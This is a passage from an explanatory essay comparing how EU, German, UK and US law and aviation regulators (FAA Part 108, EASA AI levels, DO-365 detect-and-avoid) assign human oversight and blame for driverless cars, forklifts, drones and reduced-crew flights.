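Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to move it to Section B. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the move was meant to avoid overlapping duties. In principle, a manufacturer no longer needs a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

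This removes little of importance for the manufacturer of a driverless forklift, because the supervisory function covers much of what Article 14 requires. The bigger loss may be a duty on employers. Another article of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That duty also appears not to apply to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine, which would leave workplace safety law to ensure that a competent person hears the alarm.

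Driverless cars will not have to meet Article 14, the EU AI Act's general rule on human oversight. The article will, however, apply directly from December 2027 to AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, for instance by controlling signals, because that use is on the act's separate list of high-risk uses. This does not mean that driverless cars face weaker rules overall, since vehicle approval is demanding in other ways.

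### Who takes the blame

Appointing a supervisor can make it easier to blame one person for an accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), using the Air France 447 crash as one example. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

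If someone has a duty to prevent harm but could not realistically have prevented it, blaming them is unfair. It is also bad for safety, because a company that can blame the person supervising its machine has less reason to fix the machine.

Real cases fit this argument less neatly. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, even though Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking. But the driver probably had time to stop, so the second premise is doubtful. It was unfair that one party to a shared failure took all the criminal blame.

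Courts sometimes hold companies responsible, not just the driver or pilot. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash, and the rest to the driver, who had reached for a dropped phone while using Autopilot. The French appeal court also convicted Air France and Airbus, but that took almost 17 years.

The main reply to Elish's argument is that the law can prevent people from being blamed for failures they couldn't stop. It can give the company the duty to make the vehicle drive safely, and require the supervisor to do only what a person in that position can do. This is a good reply, but it depends on how well each law matches each party's duties to what that party can do.

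Germany's driverless rules match them fairly well. The supervisor must approve a manoeuvre only when the data allow a judgement, and need not notice a hazard that the vehicle has failed to report. The keeper pays for damage regardless of fault and must insure the supervisor too. Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* expects the change from driver to supervisor to affect how liability is divided among the manufacturer, driver and keeper. A supervisor can still be personally liable for carelessness, which is reasonable if, for example, they approve a manoeuvre without looking at the video.

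Under the same act, the driver of a car that drives itself only some of the time has stricter duties. This driver may turn away from the traffic but must take over without undue delay when the system signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended. The second duty is risky for the driver because someone reading a report may not notice that the car has entered a construction zone, and a court will later decide from photographs whether that was obvious.

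The UK's user-in-charge has better protection, because under the act they become responsible for the driving mainly after a takeover request and a fixed time to respond. However, this protection depends on how long that time is. If the government authorises a car that allows ten seconds, the slowest drivers will become responsible for a vehicle they don't yet understand. The car must still deal safely with a driver who fails to respond, so a slow driver is more likely to face a penalty than a crash.

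UN Regulation 185 places duties on the manufacturer, but it governs vehicle approval and leaves national courts to decide who is to blame. Because it does not define most remote roles, a manufacturer could list a remote worker as a safeguard in its safety case without showing that the worker has the time or power to intervene.

In California, companies are fined when their driverless cars block emergency crews. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can send the company a notice, since there is no driver to ticket. However, an operator who answers a firefighter within 30 seconds but can't move the car is responsible for a problem they have no power to fix.

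The Machinery Regulation avoids the problem in its design rules by requiring the machine to be safe even if the supervisor gives a bad order. But an employer could still put one person in charge of 50 forklifts and blame them for missing an alarm. Gaube and colleagues suggest dividing oversight into layers. One person handles events in real time, developers look for faults across many runs, and compliance staff check that the organisation follows the rules. Under this arrangement, if a supervisor keeps missing alarms, someone in another layer should notice that the workload is too high.

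These laws do little for the driver of a Level 2 car, who must watch the road constantly and is responsible for whatever the car does. Elish's argument is strongest here, because the experiments on vigilance show that many people can't do this job reliably for long. The UK act helps a little by making it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could lead people to think the car drives itself.

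Liability laws also don't prevent a company from disciplining its own staff. A remote worker who gives a wrong answer after a few seconds of poor video can lose their job even if no court would hold them responsible. Good records would help such a worker, because they could show whether the worker was careless or saw the picture too late. In Germany, anyone involved in a legal claim over an accident can demand the relevant data from the vehicle's keeper, including the connection's latency.

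## Requirements for aircraft and drones

Lawmakers are still working out who should replace the driver of a driverless car. Aviation law already requires every crewed flight to have a pilot in command, who under US rules is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Regulators are now deciding how much of that role to keep.

A captain remains responsible even when a colleague or the autopilot is flying, and in an emergency may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires. Germany's Technical Supervisor has less freedom, because a shuttle's software can reject a manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies.

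However, legal authority does not guarantee control. The captains of the two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had final authority over their flights, but neither could prevent the crash. As automation increases, pilots may be left with legal authority that they have no means to exercise.

### Which tasks the pilot keeps

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts automation by what it leaves the pilot to do. FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) has four categories:

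| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all possible conditions | No | No |

The categories apply to tasks, so one drone might hold its height autonomously while a person supervises its route. Classifying each task is more precise than giving the whole aircraft a single level, but the pilot still has to understand how all the automated tasks work together. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of these tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict what the systems will do early enough to intervene. It also advises designers not to call automation a teammate or an assistant, since such words can mislead pilots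 about what it can do.

An ordinary autopilot belongs in the supervised category, and its pilot is on the loop. In the autonomous category, nobody can take over the task, so the automation has to handle every condition it could encounter.

That is very hard to prove. Hobbs and Li give the tolerable rate of catastrophic faults in civil avionics as about one in a billion, which engineers measure per flight hour. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 114 years to log a billion hours.

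Hobbs and Li think run-time assurance is the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term. In this approach, a simple monitor that engineers fully understand checks the commands of a complex controller, such as a neural network, and changes any that would break a safety limit. This works well for limits that engineers can write down, such as a minimum height. It is less useful for judging whether a particular field is a sensible place to land, a kind of problem pilots have traditionally solved.

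### Three ways to supervise a flight

The pilot's job changes as the pilot moves farther from the aircraft and becomes responsible for more of them. The table shows typical arrangements, and its last row is a judgement based on the FAA's categories.

| | Pilots on board | One remote pilot per aircraft | One person for many drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final authority | The captain | The remote pilot in command | Mostly the company, under a US proposal |
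| Means of intervention | The aircraft's own controls | A radio link | A link to each drone, or one command to several |
| Avoiding other aircraft | The pilots, with air traffic control and a collision alarm | The pilot, with sensors and alerts | The drones' software and a traffic-data service |
| If the person cannot act | The other pilot takes over | The aircraft follows its lost-link procedure | Each drone continues or lands by itself |
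| Most flying tasks | Supervised | Supervised | Alternative or autonomous |

A remote pilot has only sensor data to rely on and cannot feel a vibration or smell smoke as a captain on board can. Someone in charge of 20 drones may not have looked at the one that needs intervention.

Remote control also creates new ways to make mistakes. In April 2006, a US border-patrol Predator B was flying near Nogales, Arizona, when the pilot's console froze. The pilot moved to the neighbouring console, which a colleague had been using to work the camera. A lever that had adjusted the camera's iris now controlled the engine's fuel. The pilot had not matched its position to that of the lever on the frozen console, so changing consoles cut off the fuel. The pilot could not hear the engine stop, as a pilot on board would have, and the aircraft crashed. No one was hurt.

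### What the command link must guarantee

The remote pilot can supervise an aircraft only as well as the link allows. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes the performance of a command link by four properties:

| Property | What it measures | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The chance that the link works when the pilot needs to start an exchange | The pilot orders a climb and there is no signal |
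| Continuity | The chance that an exchange, once started, finishes within the time allowed | The signal fades halfway through the order |
| Integrity | The chance that a message arrives without an undetected error | An order to climb to 300 feet arrives as 800 feet |
| Transaction time | The longest an exchange may take before the pilot should use another procedure | The confirmation comes after the aircraft has passed its turn |

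No single figure is enough to describe a link. A link that is available 99.9 percent of the time could drop out for 3.6 seconds in every hour, which would barely affect a drone on a programmed route. It could also work for 999 hours and then fail for an hour, and the aircraft would probably have to land without its pilot's help. The properties can also conflict. Checking every message and resending the damaged ones improves integrity but adds delay.

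A slower link is acceptable if the aircraft can fly safely while waiting for the remote pilot's input, so a pilot who only changes the destination can use a slower link than one who steers by hand.

Links also need radio frequencies. On 19 November 2026, the US communications regulator agreed to open the 450 MHz band to safety data links between the ground and aircraft (Cole, 2026, *FCC Opens 450 MHz Band For Aviation Safety Data Links*). The band had carried only voice calls for high-altitude general aviation. Kurz writes in *FCC Modernizes Drone Communications, Detection Rules* that drones and air taxis will get nationwide licences instead of site-by-site ones. This should help drones that fly through many areas, but a licence doesn't guarantee that a message will arrive on time.

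### Who avoids the other aircraft

Pilots on board must look out for other aircraft and avoid them. A remote pilot can't look out of the window, so the aircraft needs a detect-and-avoid system, which uses sensors to find nearby traffic and software to predict whether the paths will cross.

For larger uncrewed aircraft, DO-365, a standard from the US body RTCA, divides the work between pilot and machine by time. The first aim is to stay "well clear" of the other aircraft, which away from airports means at least about 4,000 feet to the side or 450 feet above or below, with a wider margin if the two are closing fast. The software watches the traffic and alerts the pilot in stages:

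1. A corrective alert comes, on average, at least 55 seconds before the aircraft would stop being well clear. The pilot has time to agree a new course with air traffic control.
2. A warning comes at least 25 seconds before, again on average. The pilot should now turn immediately and tell the controller afterwards.
3. If the aircraft still come too close, a separate collision-avoidance function calculates a last-moment escape. Some systems can fly it without the pilot.

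So the pilot has about half a minute to discuss the problem and then a little under half a minute to act alone. Drivers in takeover experiments had far less time. But giving the pilot this much time requires long-range sensors. In the earlier example, a survey drone and a light aircraft closing at 95 m/s would cover 5.2 km in 55 seconds, but the drone detected the aircraft at only 2 km. A small drone with short-range sensors therefore has to do most of the avoiding itself.

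### The FAA's plan for drones out of sight

Most US companies that want to fly small drones beyond the sight of anyone on the ground need a waiver or exemption. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, that would make such flights routine at or below 400 feet for drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), including their load.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, which covers drone flights beyond visual line of sight, describes two roles that would take over the remote pilot's duties. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the flights directly and intervene when necessary to keep them safe. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, but both would have to pass a security check that could include their fingerprints and criminal record.

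*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes this as moving responsibility from the remote pilot in command to the company. The pilot in command knows what the aircraft is doing, can change it and answers for the result. Under Part 108, the coordinator would have most of the knowledge and the power to intervene, while the supervisor and the company would have most of the responsibility. That would protect the coordinator from some unfair blame. It could also leave a coordinator who wants to ground the fleet arguing with a manager who doesn't, unless the company has settled in advance who decides.

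Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* defends the change by arguing that thousands of small drones can't join busy airspace unless software can make decisions on the spot. DroneXL (2025) wants to keep the remote pilot in command as the only required role for simple, low-risk flights under human control with the aircraft people fly today. Each is right about a different kind of flight. One person inspecting a roof with one drone gains nothing from an operations supervisor, but a remote pilot can't give a hundred delivery drones the attention that the old role required.

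The FAA already plans to treat small and large operations differently. Lower-risk companies would need only a permit. For package delivery, the permit would cover up to 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each. Companies with larger fleets, or with heavier or faster drones, would need a certificate, and the FAA would review their operations more thoroughly and require a safety management system.

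Part 108 would not set a fixed number of drones per person. According to Nilsson, a company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than they can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions, and the FAA would evaluate, case by case, plans to fly several drones at once.

The mention of emergencies makes this stricter than it looks. Suppose a coordinator has 20 drones in the air when a storm arrives early, and needs 20 seconds to find each one a landing place. If every drone has five minutes of battery left, the coordinator can help 15 of them in time. The company must then either limit the coordinator to 15 drones or show that the rest can land safely by themselves. (The figures are invented, but the FAA could ask a company for real ones.)

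### Who gives way, and when the rule will arrive

Under Part 108, machines would keep drones apart. Companies could use FAA-approved automated data services to plan routes that don't conflict. Commercial UAV News says this is the first time the FAA has regulated a machine's ability to perceive and respond in a way that parallels human judgment. A company would have to fit the right sensor and also demonstrate that this function works.

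The most disputed part concerns crewed aircraft that the drones may not detect. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains that a drone would normally have the right of way over a crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. The drone must give way in these cases:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out, a transmitter that many aircraft carry, or by an approved alternative.
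- The encounter is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports.
- The crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The encounter is over one of the most densely populated areas.

This makes the drone's task easier, because software can receive a broadcast much more reliably than it can spot a silent aircraft. But it gives the pilot of the silent aircraft a very hard task. A drone 1.5 metres across, seen from 500 metres away, looks about as wide as a 2 mm bead held at arm's length. A light aircraft at 60 m/s covers those 500 metres in about eight seconds.

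Requiring every low-flying aircraft to broadcast its position would solve much of the problem. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* reports that the FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed flights below 500 feet but rejected this because of the cost. The agency plans instead to define requirements for a cheap portable device. If that device works and pilots buy it, most of the objection disappears.

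As of 3 December 2026, the FAA had not issued the final rule. It reopened comments on right of way and on these devices for two weeks in early 2026, and a long government shutdown also delayed its work. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final text since 10 July, and that the legal deadline is 7 December. Large changes seem unlikely, because a senior transport official said in July that the public version was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Until the FAA issues the final rule, the two new posts and the right-of-way rules are proposals.

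### Europe's three drone categories

European law defines a remote pilot as someone who steers an uncrewed aircraft or who, while it flies automatically, monitors its course and remains able to change that course at any time. The second half of this definition describes a person on the loop. The law classifies an operation as autonomous when the remote pilot cannot intervene. Like the FAA's category, this classification depends on what the person can do rather than on how sophisticated the drone is.

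| Category | Typical flight | Permission | May it fly with nobody able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | A drone under 25 kg, within sight and below 120 metres | None for the individual flight | No |
| Specific | A survey beyond the pilot's sight | Usually an authorisation based on a risk assessment such as SORA | Yes, if the authority accepts the risk |
| Certified | Carrying passengers, or a large drone over a crowd | Certificates for the aircraft and the company, and a pilot's licence where applicable | Possible in principle |

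In Europe's specific category, a company flying drones autonomously does not have to name a remote pilot for each flight, but it must assign the remote pilot's tasks and responsibilities to someone for every phase. Part 108 also divides the pilot's job among the company's staff, but European authorities assess most such flights individually. This suits unusual operations but slows the opening of the same service in 50 towns.

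### Where EASA draws the line

Drone categories describe the operation, while a second EASA scale classifies the AI by its relationship with the person using it. In a 2026 paper for ICAO, EASA describes four levels. Level 0 AI processes information without a link to a decision. Level 1 helps a person gather information or decide. Level 2 makes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it. Level 3, advanced automation, may run an operation with little or no real-time human intervention.

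A supervisor can therefore be on the loop at Level 2 or Level 3, but the more important distinction is within Level 3. EASA's 2023 roadmap classifies a system as Level 3A if a person can override its decisions and as Level 3B if nobody can. The roadmap's example of 3B is a system that keeps an aircraft safe after human oversight has been lost.

If a drone's link fails in mid-flight, its designer can no longer rely on the supervisor. The lost-link software therefore needs to meet the stricter standard, even if a person watches every minute of a normal flight.

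EASA has written much less guidance for Level 3 than for the lower levels. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA has since released a third issue for comment. It explores operations where the person is present only remotely or not at all, and also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

These papers are guidance, and binding rules will take longer. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the rulemaking responds to the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements, which include Article 14 on human oversight. As with cars, the act relies on aviation's own rules to apply these requirements.

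EASA published its first proposal, which gives general guidance on trustworthy AI, in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second would adapt this guidance to each area of aviation in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the second proposal was still to come in September 2026. The second proposal matters more to a supervisor because "effective oversight" means little until a rule states, for example, how soon an air traffic controller must be able to override a wrong instruction.

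### Flying with one pilot awake

Regulators have also considered allowing fewer pilots in the cockpit. Manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, which EASA calls extended minimum-crew operations. A later step would be a single pilot for the whole flight.

EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to assess whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. The researchers took today's two-pilot flights as the baseline, identified the hazards of leaving one pilot alone, and examined whether technology or new procedures could make up for the second. The main hazards were that:

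- the pilot might become incapacitated
- the pilot might become tired or fall asleep
- nobody would check the pilot's actions for mistakes
- the resting pilot might be groggy when woken
- the pilot flying might need the toilet

The study, published in 2025, found that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate an equal level of safety with present cockpits. This does not prove that the arrangement is dangerous, and a new cockpit design might make it acceptable. But the finding is a good reason not to allow the arrangement yet, because companies that want to remove a safeguard should have to show that something else does its job.

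Supporters can reply that pilots already spend time alone at the controls. One pilot may leave for the toilet, and European guidance allows a pilot to nap in the seat during a quiet part of the flight. It limits the break to about 45 minutes, to avoid deep sleep, and advises against giving that pilot control for 20 minutes afterwards. A pilot woken from a long sleep in a bunk could need even longer to be ready to take over. On Air France 447, the aircraft had already left its safe flight envelope when the captain returned from his rest.

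In that accident, two pilots were at the controls and failed to correct each other. This shows that a second pilot doesn't guarantee a good cross-check, though it hardly suggests that one pilot would have done better. A system like Autoland could deal with pilot incapacitation, which is the easiest of the hazards to handle automatically. It is harder to replace a colleague who notices and questions a problem, such as the nose being too high.

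### What roads could borrow

Mandatory reporting is the aviation requirement that would be easiest to apply to cars. Under Part 108, companies would have to tell the FAA about lost communication, unplanned landings and malfunctions that send a drone into an unauthorised area, even if nothing was damaged. The US federal reporting order for driverless cars mainly covers crashes. A similar rule for cars could cover lost connections, stops in dangerous places and wrong answers from remote staff. Such a rule would have made the Austin school bus error reportable even though nobody was hurt.

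To encourage reporting, EU aviation law restricts employers from punishing staff for honest mistakes they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious negligence. Remote workers for car companies need the same protection, because the person who gave a wrong answer is often the only one who can explain why.

Naming the person in charge would also take little effort. Part 108 would require a record of who was assigned to each flight. A car company could similarly record who was responsible for its fleet in each city at each hour, and give that person the power to stop new trips. With such a record, city officials would have known whom to contact during the San Francisco blackout, although an overloaded phone line could still have kept them waiting.

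The case for copying pilots' licences is weaker, because aviation regulators are moving away from licences for people who supervise automated drones. Meanwhile, California is about to require driving licences for people who steer cars remotely. These decisions are consistent if a licence certifies that someone can steer, because people who only answer questions or order a stop do not need that skill.

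Regulators could also approve robotaxis by area, as the FAA would approve drone flights under Part 108. A drone company would have to tell the FAA where it will fly, roughly how many flights it will make each day, and what happens if communication fails. A city could ask robotaxi companies for equivalent information and limit each fleet to the number of cars the company's staff could help during a power cut.

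Aviation's time margins, however, depend on the sky being emptier than the road. Two cars travelling towards each other at 30 mph close at 27 m/s and may pass less than two metres apart. To give a supervisor 55 seconds' notice of every such meeting, the software would have to send an alert while the cars were still 1.5 km apart, and on a busy street the alerts would be constant. Roads also have no real equivalent of air traffic control, because nobody can give each car, cyclist and pedestrian a separate clearance.

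Low-flying drones have fewer safety protections than airliners. Much of the airspace below 400 feet has no air traffic control, and some aircraft there broadcast nothing, which is the reason for the right-of-way dispute. AVweb reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. If Part 108 puts thousands more drones into that airspace, their supervisors will have less time to intervene, a problem that supervisors of cars already face.
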